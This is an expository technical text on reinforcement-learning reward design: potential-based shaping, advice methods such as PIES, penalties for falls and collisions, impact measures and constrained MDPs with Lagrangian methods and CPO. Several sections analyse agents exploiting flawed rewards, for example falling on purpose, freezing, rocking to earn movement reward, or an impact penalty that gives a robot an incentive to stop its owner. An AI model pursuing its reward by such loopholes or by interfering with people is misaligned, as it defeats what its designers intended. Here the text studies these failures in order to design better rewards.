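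Ng and colleagues also showed that potential-based shaping is necessary, but in a limited sense that is easy to overstate. Take any bonus that isn't the difference of two potentials. There will be some environment and some task reward for which that bonus makes a bad policy optimal. So a designer who knows nothing about the environment can be sure only of potential-based bonuses. (Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number is also safe, since it changes no ranking.)

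A bonus that isn't potential-based can still work in a particular environment. In the dock example, a bonus of 0.2 per move closer, with no penalty for moving away, is not potential-based, but it does no harm because it is below the limit of 0.27. If the designer halves the dock reward, the limit falls to about 0.13 and the same bonus makes the robot loop. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem by characterising all the transformations of a reward function that preserve a given task's optimal policies. Few designers know their environment well enough to use other bonuses safely, which is the main argument for potential-based ones.

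### Choosing a potential

Although any potential is safe, Klassen and Parr both say the best one approximates the value of each state, meaning the return that the best policy would get from there. In the dock robot example without falls, the values of the positions 4, 3, 2 and 1 moves from the dock are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. If the designer uses these as potentials and gives the dock itself 0, the first move toward the dock earns 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.729 = 0, and so do the next two. The last move earns the dock reward of 1 minus a potential of 1, which is also 0. Standing still at the start earns −0.07, and stepping back from the second position to the first earns −0.15. Because only wrong moves bring an immediate penalty, the robot never has to look more than one move ahead.

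A designer who knew all these values would not need to train the robot, so a rough estimate has to suffice. Ng and colleagues tried one in a grid world where each step gave a reward of −1 and the agent moved in its chosen direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. From most squares, a step toward the goal made about 0.8 squares of progress on average, so they set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. At 10 squares from the goal, the potential was −12.5, an estimate of the total reward for the remaining steps.

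A harder version of the grid had four flags that the agent had to pick up in order before going to the goal. Distance to the goal is a poor guide here, because the next flag may lie in the opposite direction. Ng and colleagues instead used the number of subgoals completed:

Φ = −t × (5 − n − 0.5)/5

where n is the number of flags collected so far and t is an estimate of the total number of steps. The 0.5 places the agent halfway to its next subgoal on average. With two flags in hand, the formula puts half of the work still ahead. The state must include the number of flags collected, since otherwise the potential wouldn't be a function of the state.

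Parr gives a similar example for cart-pole, a standard task in which a cart moves to keep a pole upright on top of it. If the agent loses reward only when the pole falls, all the states before the fall look alike to it at first. With a potential of minus the pole's angle from upright, the agent gets feedback within a few moves that tipping is bad. Designers can also build potentials from demonstrations.

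### Where the guarantee stops

The cancellation in the proof depends on conditions that are easy to break by accident, particularly in code written for a different task.

In an endless task, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) has to vanish. It always does if the potential is bounded, but may not otherwise. For example, if the potential in an endless corridor grows by a factor of 1/0.9 with every step, a discount factor of 0.9 exactly offsets the growth, so a robot that walks forever ends up with more shaping reward than one that stays put. With a potential proportional to distance, the term still vanishes, because discounting eventually shrinks it faster than the growing distance increases it.

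When an episode ends, the leftover term remains, and its size depends on where the agent stopped. The usual fix is to set the potential of every final state to 0. Bahrpeyma cites a 2017 result by Grześ that a learner can otherwise converge to a different solution, and adds that a learned potential won't satisfy this condition unless the designer imposes it.

The dock robot's episodes can end at the dock or in a fall from the ledge. A fall happens on the second move, two moves short of the dock. Suppose the program leaves the fallen robot with the potential of that position, −1. The trip then collects 0.65 + 0.9 × 0.60 = 1.19 in shaping rewards, while every other trip collects 2, so the designer has added an unintended penalty of 0.81 for falling. With a 10% risk of a fall, the penalty lowers the expected return of the ledge route by 0.08. The robot still takes the ledge, because that route's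 lead over the long one is 0.18. If the potential were −1.2 for each move left, the penalty would be large enough to make the robot take the long route. That choice would result from an error in the potential assigned after a fall, even if many designers would be happy with it, and a different potential would have reversed it.

Without discounting, the proof also requires that every policy eventually reach a final state from which no more reward is available. Klassen states this as a condition on the environment. Without it, the returns that the proof compares may not be finite.

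#### Potentials that change during training

Designers sometimes revise a potential during training, for example as the agent's own value estimates improve. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the guarantee can survive this, provided the agent receives

F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

where Φₖ is the potential in force when the agent leaves s and Φₖ₊₁ the one in force when it arrives in s′. What matters is that the agent pays back on departure exactly what it received on arrival. Suppose the robot reaches a doorway with a potential of −1, and the designer raises this to 0 before the robot leaves. If the arrival reward used the old number and the departure reward uses the new one, they no longer cancel, and the robot has paid a penalty for happening to be in the doorway at that moment.

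Learners that reuse old experience can run into this problem unnoticed. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of updating the shaping rewards in a memory of past moves. If the program recomputes the potential of the state the agent reached but keeps the old potential for the state it left, the proof no longer applies. If it recomputes both with the current potential, each batch of experience again has a valid shaping reward. The learner then faces a series of slightly different tasks as the potential changes, and the theorem doesn't cover how well it learns under those changes. When the potential depends on something inside the learner, such as its value estimates, the guarantee covers only a larger decision problem whose states include those quantities, and it doesn't automatically carry over to the original task.

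#### Advice about actions

A potential rates states, but people often want to give advice about actions: turn left here, don't brake there. An extension from 2003 by Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan lets the potential depend on the action as well:

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a is the current action and a′ the next one. The sum still telescopes, but what remains is −Φ(s, a), which differs from one action to another in the same state. The agent therefore has to add Φ(s, a) back to its estimates before it chooses.

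The advice can backfire if the agent doesn't add the potentials back before choosing an action. At the start of the short route, again without falls, moving forward is worth 0.729, and standing still for one move before setting off is worth 0.656. Suppose the advice is to move forward, with a potential of 0.5 for that action and 0 for standing still. The shaped values are 0.229 for moving forward and 0.656 for standing still, so an agent that picks the higher value stands still, against the advice. Adding the potentials back restores the original order.

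### Turning arbitrary advice into a potential

Even with actions included, a potential is an awkward way to express advice. An expert would rather say "one point for each move right or down" than work out a table of potentials with the right differences. In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method, dynamic potential-based advice, that was meant to do the conversion automatically. The agent learns a second set of values alongside its own, treating the expert's advice, with its sign reversed, as the reward. Once this set has settled, its values satisfy

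Φ(s, a) = −advice + γΦ(s′, a′)

and rearranging gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = advice. The shaping reward has the required form and yet equals whatever the expert asked for. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that if the potential starts at 0 everywhere, the agent has nothing to add back and can choose its actions as usual.

The claim that this method preserves the optimal policy should have raised doubts, because the method accepts any advice, including one point for each move toward the goal and no penalty for moving away. If the claim were true, no bonus could do harm, yet Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle received a bonus of this kind and failed to reach its goal.

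Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the mistake. The agent has to add back the current potential of each action, not the initial one, which is correct only for the first state and action that the agent visits. As the potential moves away from 0, the agent's choices become increasingly biased.

They confirmed this in a 2 × 2 grid with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and an expert who gave a reward of 1 for every move away from it. With their discount factor of 0.3, stepping into the goal from a neighbouring square is worth 1, while stepping away and back forever would bring about 1.10 in advice rewards. Over 50 runs, the agent using the 2015 method failed to settle on the best policy, and more random exploration at the start didn't help. An agent that added back the current potential found the best policy. However,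 when the expert gave good advice, this corrected agent learned more slowly than one with no advice. The potentials it added back were more negative than those used in its earlier rewards, so the correction discouraged the moves the expert recommended.

#### Policy-invariant explicit shaping

Behboudian and colleagues' remedy is to leave the reward function alone. Their agent learns its Q-values from the original reward only, and keeps the values it learned from the advice separate. When it acts on its estimates, it chooses the action with the highest

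Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

Φ comes from the negated advice, so subtracting it favours the actions the expert recommends. The weight ξ (xi) starts at 1 and falls by a fixed amount after each episode until it reaches 0. After that, the agent acts only on what it has learned about the real task. Behboudian and colleagues call the method policy-invariant explicit shaping, or PIES.

In the 2 × 2 grid, PIES found the best policy despite the bad expert, and it learned a little faster with the good one. The speed-up was clearer in a 20 × 20 grid and in cart-pole. In the larger grid, the expert favoured moves right and down, toward the goal in the far corner. In cart-pole, the expert favoured pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. In both tasks, PIES learned faster than both an agent without advice and the corrected version of the 2015 method.

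These tasks are small, and the comparison favours PIES because Behboudian and colleagues tuned how fast the advice faded to suit its quality. In the small grid, it faded over 5 episodes when it was bad and over 50 when it was good. Someone who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't do this, and risks either many episodes of bad behaviour by fading it slowly or wasting good advice by fading it fast. The agent must also still be exploring after the advice has gone, or it may keep behaviour it picked up from the advice without trying alternatives. Still, influencing the agent's choices while leaving its reward untouched seems logically sound to me, because the advice can't become part of the task.

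### Learning speed and half-trained agents

The theorem does not imply that a potential speeds up learning. Bahrpeyma stresses that such results identify shaping rewards that leave the solution unchanged, and that proofs of a benefit are few and apply to particular methods. Suppose the dock robot's designer gets the sign wrong and uses a potential of +0.5 for each move left to the dock. The moves toward the dock now bring −0.65, −0.60, −0.55 and −0.50, and standing still brings −0.20. Docking remains the best policy, with a return of −1.27 against −2 for standing still forever. But the robot first learns that approaching the dock is penalized, and it must take all four losses before it can learn that docking makes up for them. Parr observes that a terrible potential can slow learning and waste exploration, though the damage is limited because the optimal policy stays the same.

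Even a sensible potential can mislead a robot that has just started learning. With the correct sign, standing still at the start gives a reward of 0.20 per move. If all the robot's estimates begin at 0 and it stands still first, it can get stuck there, as it did on the long route, even though moving forward would give 0.65 at once. Random exploration eventually gets it moving. The designer can also change the starting estimates or add a constant to the potential. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for some learners, changing the starting estimates is interchangeable with potential-based shaping.

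In Molinghen and Lenaerts's experiments, delaying the shaping rewards made the learned policies worse without changing the best possible policy.

The gap matters most when mistakes during training can do serious damage. On the ledge, the rule for final states requires a potential of 0 after a fall, so a fall gives a reward of 0 + 1.5 = 1.5, whereas a safe step along the ledge gives 0.60. This doesn't favor falling in the long run, because a robot that stays on the ledge collects the same 1.5 over the rest of its trip, plus the dock reward. But a robot that has just started to learn has no useful estimates for the rest of the trip. Its first fall raises its estimate of the ledge move more than its first safe crossing does, making it more likely to return to the ledge until its estimates for the later moves catch up.

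## Penalising undesired states

A potential-based bonus can't keep the dock robot off the ledge, because it leaves the best policy unchanged, and the best policy for the dock reward is to take the ledge. A designer who wants to prevent the falls has to change the task reward itself, usually by adding a penalty, which is a negative reward for entering an undesired state or taking an undesired action. The penalty has to be large enough to change what a trained agent does but small enough that an untrained agent keeps attempting the task, and often no single value meets both conditions.

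### Penalising the fall or the ledge

The designer could penalise the robot for having fallen, which is a state, or for walking along the ledge, which is an action that sometimes leads to that state. (The same choice comes up with cars, ships and the outputs of language models.) With a fall penalty of P and a discount factor of 0.9, the expected returns are

Short route: 0.656 − 0.1 × 0.9 × P

Long route: 0.478

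because the robot falls 10% of the time, on its second move. The long route becomes better once P exceeds about 1.98. A charge for walking along the ledge only has to exceed about 0.198, because the robot pays it on every trip instead of one trip in ten. The robot also learns about this charge from its first safe crossing, whereas it can learn about the fall penalty only by falling.

The ledge charge has the drawback of discouraging safer ways of using the ledge. Suppose the robot could cross slowly, taking one extra move but cutting the risk of a fall to 1%. With a fall penalty of 2, the expected return of the slow crossing is about 0.63, well above that of the long route. With a charge of 0.2 for each move on the ledge, the slow robot incurs the charge twice and its expected return is only 0.31, so it takes the long route. The fall penalty avoids this problem because it lets the robot learn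 its own way to avoid falling.

Research on self-driving cars has many examples of the second kind. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed reward functions from 19 publications and judged that at least 13 of them rewarded or penalised ways of driving as well as outcomes. Some penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. Another rewarded staying near the centre of the track, and its designers acknowledged that this kept their car from taking the best line.

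Penalising only the outcome, as these examples suggest, can leave the agent with no margin for error. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach a target behind two pillars that it couldn't observe. The pillars drifted by up to 15 mm around fixed positions, so the arm could learn roughly where they were. One reward function penalised the arm for each step inside a pillar. Another added a penalty for coming within 8 cm of a pillar, which grew as the arm got closer.

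The arms with only the contact penalty passed 9.6 mm from the pillars on average, and those with the nearness penalty passed at 47.9 mm. Hao then widened the pillars from a radius of 30 mm to 55 mm without retraining the arms. Those with the nearness penalty still reached the target without touching a pillar in 89.4% of episodes, but the others did so in only 9.5%. Keeping the larger distance made their paths about 19% longer, and at the end of training the arms with the nearness penalty reached the target in 93.5% of episodes, compared with 99.0% for the others.

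A contact penalty is the same for a near miss as for a wide one, and a step cost gives the arm a reason to cut corners. Making the contact penalty larger doesn't change this. Hao tried penalties 25 and 50 times the original, training ten arms with each. With the widest pillars, only one arm trained at 25 times and two at 50 times still succeeded at least half the time, compared with all 30 arms trained with the nearness penalty.

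This is good evidence, but it comes from a single simulated task. It suggests that a penalty for being near an undesired state is worth its drawbacks when the world may differ from training in ways the agent can't observe. If the dock robot's ledge might be icy next winter, a designer might reasonably penalise walking on it now.

### The novice and the trained robot

A fall penalty of 1.98 suits a robot that has finished learning but is too large for an untrained one, which moves more or less at random. Suppose the untrained robot reaches the dock in 5% of episodes, falls in 50% and does neither in the rest. Without discounting, its average return is 0.05 − 0.5 × P, where P is the fall penalty. Standing still returns 0, so it is the better choice once P exceeds 0.1. (Discounting would lower this limit if falls tend to come sooner than arrivals.) The trained robot needs a penalty about 20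 times this limit, so no constant penalty suits both stages.

More generally, trying is better than standing still as long as

P < (share of episodes that reach the dock) / (share that end in a fall)

At a penalty of 1.98, the robot has to reach the dock about twice as often as it falls before trying is better than not trying. The penalty the trained robot needs in order to take the long route also depends on the discount factor. It is only 0.77 when the discount factor is 0.95, and the robot needs no penalty when the discount factor is near 1.

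Changing the robot's choice between two routes is a modest aim. A designer may also want the robot to stay put when no route is safe enough. Knox and colleagues test this with an indifference point, which is the chance of success at which a reward function rates a risky attempt and doing nothing equally:

G(idle) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

where G is the return of each outcome and p is the chance of success. For the dock robot, again without discounting, success returns 1, idling 0 and a fall −P. The robot should therefore set out whenever its chance of falling is below 1/(1 + P). With a penalty of 1.98, it would accept a 34% chance of falling. To make it refuse any trip with more than a one-in-a-thousand chance, the designer would need a penalty of 999, which is about 10,000 times what the novice can bear. Some designers avoid such numbers by setting a limit on falls outside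 the reward.

#### Penalties that are too small

Knox and colleagues calculated returns for nine of the published driving rewards. Under seven of them, a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination gets a higher return than one that stays parked. The researchers also calculated how many kilometres per collision a car must average under each function for driving to give a higher return than staying parked. Even the strictest threshold allowed 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as they estimated for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17.

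One of the nine was for a racing video game, so real road safety isn't a fair standard for it. The calculation also leaves out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. And an indifference point shows how much risk a reward function would tolerate, but the trained car may be much safer. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) trained simulated cars with a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and a penalty of 0.75 for each collision or departure from the road. Cars could carry on after a collision, so one that collided once and then reached its goal earned 0.25, more than a parked car. Yet on 10,000 unseen traffic scenes, 99.8% of cars reached their goals and about 0.4% collided. A car can usually avoid a collision without giving up much reward, so even a weak penalty is enough. A weak penalty fails when safety and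 the goal conflict, as they do on the ledge.

The penalties may be so small because designers tune rewards by trial and error. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward this way until the agent learned a satisfactory policy. A designer who does this will probably drop any penalty that stops an inexperienced agent from learning, even if the penalty accurately reflects the harm of a crash.

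#### Penalties that are too large

Kwiatkowski, Kalogeiton and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds*, varied the collision penalty for simulated pedestrians. In one scene, 12 agents had to cross a circle to the opposite side. Reaching the goal earned 10, and the best collision penalty was near 0.05 for each time step in contact. With larger or smaller penalties, fewer agents reached their goals. A penalty near 0.05 may have worked best partly because the researchers had tuned the learning algorithm's settings with the penalty at 0.05.

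The researchers tried penalties of up to 20 in another scene, where 50 agents crossed at the intersection of two corridors. At 20, most of the agents stood still. This was the best result by their measure of efficiency, which was the energy a person would use. Standing still uses half as much energy per second as walking at the ideal speed, and the episodes were too short for the energy used while waiting to add up. Anyone who looked only at energy use and collisions would have chosen a penalty of 20.

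*Embodied Visual Navigation with Automatic Curriculum Learning in Real Environments* (Morad, Mecca and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that froze in a different way, by spinning in place. The agent used a camera to search indoor spaces for an object. It earned 1 for finding the object and lost a fraction of that for a collision, which also ended the episode. It learned to spin because turning on the spot can't cause a collision. An exploration bonus for reaching new positions got it moving. The paper mentions the spinning only briefly and gives no figures for it. Morad and colleagues also retrained the winner of a 2019 navigation challenge in one scene, where collisions were penalised and ended the episode. It failed to learn an effective policy over five runs.

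Early penalties may also have a lasting effect. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, trained a value-based agent to cross a grid-world island without entering the water. Entering the water brought a penalty and ended the episode, and only reaching the goal earned a reward. The agent explored at first, but then moved back and forth between two or three squares near its start until time ran out. Its value estimates were low across the whole island, even far from the water.

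When Mani and colleagues also gave the agent its distance to the nearest water, it learned low values for squares beside the water and higher values for squares inland, and it reached the goal. They attribute the first agent's caution to primacy bias, the lasting influence of early experience on a learner. That is plausible, but the experiment changed what the agent could observe, not when it received penalties. It shows more directly that an agent must be able to tell dangerous places from safe ones, or a penalty in one place will make it avoid all of them.

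### When failure ends the episode

When each step carries a penalty, a fall that ends the episode lets the robot avoid the remaining step penalties. Suppose every move gives a reward of −1 and there is no discounting. Without a fall penalty, falling on move 2 gives a return of −2 and taking the long route gives −8. Falling therefore gives a higher return than the long route if the fall penalty is below 6.

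The robot can also try to cross the ledge. This returns −4 if it succeeds and −2 − P if it falls, which averages −3.8 − 0.1 × P. The best policy then depends on the penalty as follows:

| Fall penalty | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below 2 | Fall off the ledge on purpose |
| 2 to 42 | Try to cross the ledge |
| Above 42 | Take the long route |

With a step cost, falling is even more attractive to a robot early in training. If the robot would otherwise wander for 100 moves before finding the dock, the penalty for falling must exceed 98 to make wandering the better choice. The robot therefore needs a large penalty to keep it from falling on purpose, but if it has a goal reward instead of a step cost, a larger penalty makes it stand still.

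This may explain what happened in Hao's preliminary runs, where a collision ended the episode. Without the nearness penalty, the arm's collision rate rose to 100% during training. The published reward function subtracts 0.05 plus the arm's distance from the target in metres at each step, and 0.2 for a collision. If the preliminary runs used the same values, an arm 20 cm from the target lost 0.25 per step, so a collision reduced the reward by less than one more step did. Hao reported the result in one sentence and then made collisions non-terminal, so this explanation remains untested.

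A step penalty and a terminal penalty for failure can work together if the designer checks that the step penalties won't add up to more than the failure penalty. In *Taming an autonomous surface vehicle for path following and collision avoidance*, Meyer, Robinson and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated vessel to follow a path between obstacles. A constant penalty on every step kept it from waiting in a safe place, and a collision ended the episode with a penalty of up to 2,000. When the reward gave equal weight to following the path and avoiding obstacles, the collision penalty was 1,000. The penalty for standing still in open water, far from the path, was about 0.6 per step. With their discount factor of 0.999, that adds up to only 600 over an endless wait, so the vessel had no reason to crash to escape the step penalty.

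The designer can also end the episode on failure without any penalty, an option Cornelisse and colleagues discuss for their simulated cars. A car that collides disappears and can no longer earn the goal reward, so the loss of that reward serves as the penalty. Because no reward is negative, the value estimates can't become too pessimistic. But early in training most cars would disappear within 10 steps, so they would gather little experience from further along the road. For the dock robot, this option is the same as the original goal reward, under which the trained robot takes the ledge.

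### Keeping the agent moving

Designers can raise the penalty during training, let the agent continue after a failure, or reward it for moving.

Knox and colleagues propose that the designer choose a collision penalty that reflects acceptable risk, start training with a smaller one, and increase it as the agent improves. They treat the temporary reduction as a form of shaping. Once the penalty reaches its chosen value, the agent learns from the true reward, so the best policy is the intended one. They didn't test the proposal.

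In the dock example, the designer could keep the penalty below the robot's ratio of arrivals to falls until it reaches about 2, but by then the robot may have settled on the ledge. At a penalty of 2.2, the short route is worth 0.458 and the long route 0.478. If the robot has never tried the long route, its estimate for it is still 0, so it keeps taking the ledge unless it explores. The ledge looks worse than an untried route only when the penalty exceeds about 7.3, and then standing still looks just as good as the long route. A schedule therefore has to raise the penalty while the agent is still exploring. It also leads to more falls early on, which can be expensive with a real robot.

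Meyer and colleagues used a related method without a schedule. They drew the weight on path following at random for each episode and gave it to the vessel as an input, so a single policy learned many degrees of caution. With all the weight on path following, the collision penalty fell to zero, but the vessel still reached the goal in 87 of 100 test episodes. It strayed 22 metres from its path on average. With almost all the weight on avoiding obstacles, it succeeded in all 100 episodes and strayed 67 metres on average. The designer can choose between these behaviours after training, once their results are known.

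Letting the agent continue after a failure gives it more chances to find the goal, and it stops a step cost from making failure attractive. Hao chose this option, as did Cornelisse and colleagues, who warn that a randomly moving car still hits things far more often than it reaches its goal, so it may learn to freeze unless it explores enough. The agent may also learn to fail on its way to the goal. Hao's arms could pass through a pillar, and nearly all of them reached the target even under a policy that collided in 80% of episodes. Hao therefore counted only collision-free arrivals as successes. Outside a simulator, a robot that has fallen off a ledge usually can't continue, so the designer has to pay someone to put it back.

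A reward for movement directly discourages freezing, but its size is hard to set. Morad and colleagues' agent learned to spin even though its reward function included a movement reward. Under their reported settings, this reward was 0.002 for a typical step, so the agent needed 125 such steps to make up for one collision.

Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used large penalties to train a simulated car to get out of narrow dead ends. The car earned 500 for escaping and lost 100 for a collision or 500 for a crash. To discourage freezing, they also gave it a reward on every step equal to its speed plus its rate of turn. They set the penalties far higher than anything the car could gain from movement.

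That is true of a single step but not of a whole episode. With its wheels fully turned, the car could earn up to about 4.6 per step by rocking back and forth. Over 500 steps this adds up to about 2,290, more than four times the reward for escaping. Their discount factor of 0.99 cuts it to about 455, slightly less than an immediate escape is worth. The trained car escaped more often than the conventional planners they compared it with, so rocking evidently didn't replace escaping. With a discount factor closer to 1, it might have. Booth and colleagues found the same mistake among expert reward designers, who judged each action by itself instead of adding up the rewards over time.

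A living penalty like the one Meyer and colleagues used seems safer than a movement reward, because it doesn't reward an agent for moving pointlessly. It still needs a failure penalty large enough to keep the agent from ending the episode early.

Mani and colleagues' solution does not change the reward. Real agents rarely know in advance where the dangers are, so the team trained a second network on the agent's own experience to predict how many steps away the nearest failure was, and fed its predictions to the policy. They tested this on a robot hand, a driving simulator and two navigation tasks, with five training runs each, and report better performance and fewer failures than the same algorithms achieved without it. This looks like the best-supported remedy of the group for an agent that can't distinguish safe places from dangerous ones. It won't help if the penalty is the wrong size,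 since a robot that knows the danger will still take the ledge if the penalty for falling is too small.

### Side effects nobody listed

All these penalties require the designer to think of the undesired state in advance. Knox and colleagues repeat a warning from Amodei and colleagues that leaving something out of a reward function "implicitly expresses indifference" to it. If the dock robot's reward doesn't account for a crate in its way, the robot will push the crate wherever is quickest. Amodei and colleagues suggested penalising the agent's overall impact on its environment when a designer can't list everything that matters.

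Relative reachability, which Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues proposed in 2018, measures impact by the options the agent has destroyed:

penalty = β × (1/N) × Σ max(R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0)

Here s is the current state and b is a baseline state. The sum runs over all N states x, and R(s, x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can reach x from s and 0 if it can't. The weight β sets how much the penalty counts against the task reward.

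Suppose the robot can be in 10 places and the crate in 5, which makes 50 states. If the robot pushes the crate into a corner from which it can't retrieve it, only the 10 states with the crate in that corner remain reachable. The other 40 are lost, so the penalty is 0.8 × β, without the designer having to specify that crates matter. If the robot pushes the crate along a wall and could push it back, all 50 states remain reachable and the penalty is zero.

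The result depends heavily on the baseline. Using the state in which the robot started, an obvious choice, penalises the robot even for changes it didn't cause. If the crate's owner takes it away, all the states with the crate in the room become unreachable, and the robot is penalised. The robot can avoid the penalty by stopping the owner, so this baseline gives it an incentive to interfere. The baseline also penalises any irreversible change that the task itself requires, such as using up glue. If β is large, the robot gets a higher return by not doing the task.

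A second baseline is the state the world would have reached if the robot had done nothing since the start. The designer needs a way to predict that state, such as a simulator. The owner would have taken the crate anyway, so the robot has no reason to interfere. However, a robot that does nothing always matches this baseline, so it receives no penalty for watching a fire it could have put out. If the penalty counts any difference from the baseline, a robot that earns a reward for catching a falling vase can also reduce its penalty by dropping the vase afterwards, because the vase would have broken without the robot.

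Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed in 2019, resets its baseline at every step. It takes a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and estimates how well the agent could pursue each one after its chosen action and after doing nothing for one step. The penalty is proportional to the size of the differences, whether the agent's ability to pursue the goals rises or falls. Once the robot has caught the vase, doing nothing means continuing to hold it, so dropping it brings a new penalty instead of cancelling an old one.

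Both teams tested their methods in small grid worlds, where doing nothing is usually harmless. But a car on a bend leaves the road if it does nothing. Steering keeps far more of the car's options open than doing nothing, and attainable utility preservation would penalise the car for staying on the road because the method counts gains as well as losses.

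## Setting limits outside the reward

An agent trained with a penalty for harm still causes harm whenever doing so gains more reward than the penalty subtracts. The dock robot's designer can set the penalty for each fall to 1 or 10, but no penalty directly specifies a limit of 5 falls in 100 trips. A constraint specifies that limit and leaves the training algorithm to find the penalty needed to meet it.

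OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that pays a fine for each collision. The designer chooses an acceptable collision rate rather than a fixed fine, and training raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

### The constrained problem

A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, is an MDP with one or more cost functions, each with a limit. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define its solution as the policy with the highest expected return among those that keep every expected cost within its limit. With a single cost, the problem is to

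maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_R(π) is the expected return of policy π, J_C(π) is its expected total cost, and d is the limit. For the dock robot, let the cost be 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise, without discounting, so that d = 0.05 means 5 falls per 100 trips. The ledge is worth 0.656 and causes 10 falls per 100 trips, while the long route is worth 0.478 and causes none. The robot can therefore take the ledge on half of its trips:

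0.5 × 0.656 + 0.5 × 0.478 = 0.567

In theory, the best policy is to choose between the routes by tossing a coin, because taking the ledge more often would break the limit and taking it less often would reduce the return.

The robot's owner may not like this policy, because each ledge trip is as dangerous as before and the robot takes it only because of how the coin landed. If the owner insists on the same route every time, only the long one meets the limit, and the expected return drops to 0.478.

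A limit also doesn't reward a policy for being safer than the limit requires. Suppose the robot can cross the ledge slowly, as in the previous section, with a 1% risk of falling and an expected return of 0.650. The best policy under the limit still uses the fast crossing on 44% of trips. Compared with always crossing slowly, this raises the return by only 0.003 and increases falls from 1 to 5 per 100 trips. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, defend limits on the grounds that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which lowering the cost doesn't make a system usefully safer. That may be true of keeping a motor under its torque limit, but any reduction in the risk of falling off a ledge makes the robot safer.

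### The Lagrangian method

The most common way to train an agent under a limit is the Lagrangian method, which turns the constrained problem into a series of ordinary ones. It moves the limit into the objective with a multiplier λ (lambda) that can't be negative:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d)

Suppose an opponent picks λ after the policy is fixed, aiming to make L as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, and the opponent can lower L without bound by raising λ. If the policy stays within the limit, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves just the expected return. The policy that does best against this opponent therefore solves the constrained problem.

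The method then reverses the order, fixing λ first and then looking for the best policy. With λ fixed, λ × d is a constant, so the best policy is the one that maximises J_R − λ × J_C. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise this by training on the reward minus λ times the cost at each step. Reversing the order can change the answer in some optimisation problems, but *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) cites a 2019 proof by Paternain and colleagues that it does not do so in a CMDP.

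To find the right λ, the algorithm measures the policy's cost after each round of training and sets

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (J_C − d))

where η (eta) is a step size. The multiplier rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the cost is below it.

For the dock robot, let η be 1, and suppose the robot finds its best policy between updates. At λ = 0 it takes the ledge, exceeds the limit by 0.05, and λ rises by 0.05. After 36 updates λ is 1.80. The ledge is now worth 0.656 − 0.1 × 1.80 = 0.476, slightly less than the long route, so the robot switches. It stops falling, λ drops to 1.75, and the ledge is better again. From then on λ moves back and forth around the price at which the two routes tie:

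(0.656 − 0.478) / 0.1 = 1.78 per fall

Averaged over these updates, the robot takes the ledge half the time. (The previous section put this price at 1.98 because it discounted the penalty by one move.)

A fixed penalty below 1.78 gives 10 falls per 100 trips, and one above it gives none. At exactly 1.78, every mixture of the two routes is equally good, so the reward doesn't favour the one that meets the limit. The designer could instead penalise the square of the policy's excess over the limit. *CSPO* (2026) notes that smooth penalties of this kind typically match the constrained problem only as their weight goes to infinity, and that large weights can make training noisy and the policy overcautious. The dock robot's best mixture has 5.9 falls per 100 trips with a weight of 100 and 5.1 with a weight of 1,000.

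λ also oscillates in larger problems. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) trace violations during training to this oscillation and to overshoot. Their update also responds to the size of the current violation and to how fast the cost is changing, like a thermostat that reduces the heat before the room reaches the right temperature.

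### Constrained policy optimisation and Safety Gym

The Lagrangian method is only expected to produce a policy within the limit at the end of training. Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimisation (CPO) to stay close to the limit throughout training. Each update searches near the current policy for the best policy whose estimated cost is within the limit, and calculates the multiplier from scratch instead of adjusting the previous one.

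"Constrained Policy Optimization" compared CPO with a Lagrangian method and with fixed penalties. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle, but there was a limit on how long it could spend outside a narrower safe zone. With a fixed penalty of 1, the robot far exceeded the limit, and with a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward. The Lagrangian method kept the time outside the zone near the limit until about the 350th update, when the robot learned to run and that time rose sharply before the penalty multiplier had adjusted. CPO kept it close to the limit.

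CPO's theoretical guarantee is weaker than this performance suggests. It allows an update to exceed the limit by up to √(2δ) × γ × ε/(1 − γ)², where δ is the largest permitted change in the policy and ε is the most that the new policy's choice of action in any one state is expected to change future cost. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 1,400 × ε.

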